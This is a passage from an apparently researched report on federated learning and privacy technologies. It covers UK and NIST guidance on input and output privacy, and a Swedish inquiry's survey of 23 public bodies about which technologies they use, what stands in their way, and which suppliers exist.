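The British data-protection regulator, the ICO, is reviewing its guidance page *Federated learning* because of a change in the law. It also contributed *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) to a series that the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit published with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The series separates input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which protects the training data against people who study the finished model. The Swedish case was difficult because secure aggregation and encryption provide input privacy, whereas IMY's two attacks concern output privacy.

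NIST's own publications are voluntary but more technical. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) stresses that a value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless it is clear what is being protected, which for the pump operators could be one reading or a whole plant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies attacks and defences, notes that limiting the size of updates and adding noise reduce tampering somewhat but do not eliminate it, and usually lower accuracy.

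None of the data-protection guidance extends beyond personal data. It covers a pump log that shows which technician worked which shift, but not the throughput of a chemical line. No regulator in these cases examined whether model updates reveal trade secrets, so the six firms would have to commission that review themselves.

### What practitioners report

In autumn 2025, the Swedish inquiry surveyed 38 public bodies that handle large amounts of data, and 23 answered. The inquiry asked which privacy technologies they used and for what purposes, where else they might use them, and what the greatest obstacles were.

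| Technology | Users among the 23 respondents |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation | 20 |
| Pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) | 18 |
| Synthetic data | 10 |
| Trusted hardware | 9 |
| Differential privacy | 2 |
| Federated learning | 2 |
| Multi-party computation | 1 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0 |

Nine respondents reported using trusted hardware, while hardly any reported using the other modern methods of protected computing. The questionnaire used the Swedish term for "secure" rather than "trusted" execution environments, so some respondents may have meant an ordinary well-guarded server. The counts for other entries may be too low, because some defence and law-enforcement bodies declined to answer on grounds of secrecy.

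Respondents named technical complexity and a lack of knowledge as the greatest obstacles. They also mentioned unclear legal conditions, old computer systems, a lack of standards and the loss of useful detail in protected data. In workshops, participants added that they did not know how strong the law required encryption to be, or what would happen if somebody broke it later. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December make the worry about later breaks more reasonable than it may have seemed at the time.

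Companies cannot always buy a finished product. The inquiry searched company websites and published reports and found individual Swedish suppliers of platforms for federated learning, differential privacy and trusted hardware. It found no Swedish suppliers of ready-made homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, and only one company in the EU that specialised in homomorphic encryption. The search may have missed suppliers that advertise little.

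Interviews such as those by Kuo and colleagues reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses, but a sample of 21 people is too small to show how common each reason is. Neither study covers manufacturing, and it is still unknown how many factories share readable updates and how many have ever checked their platform's configuration.
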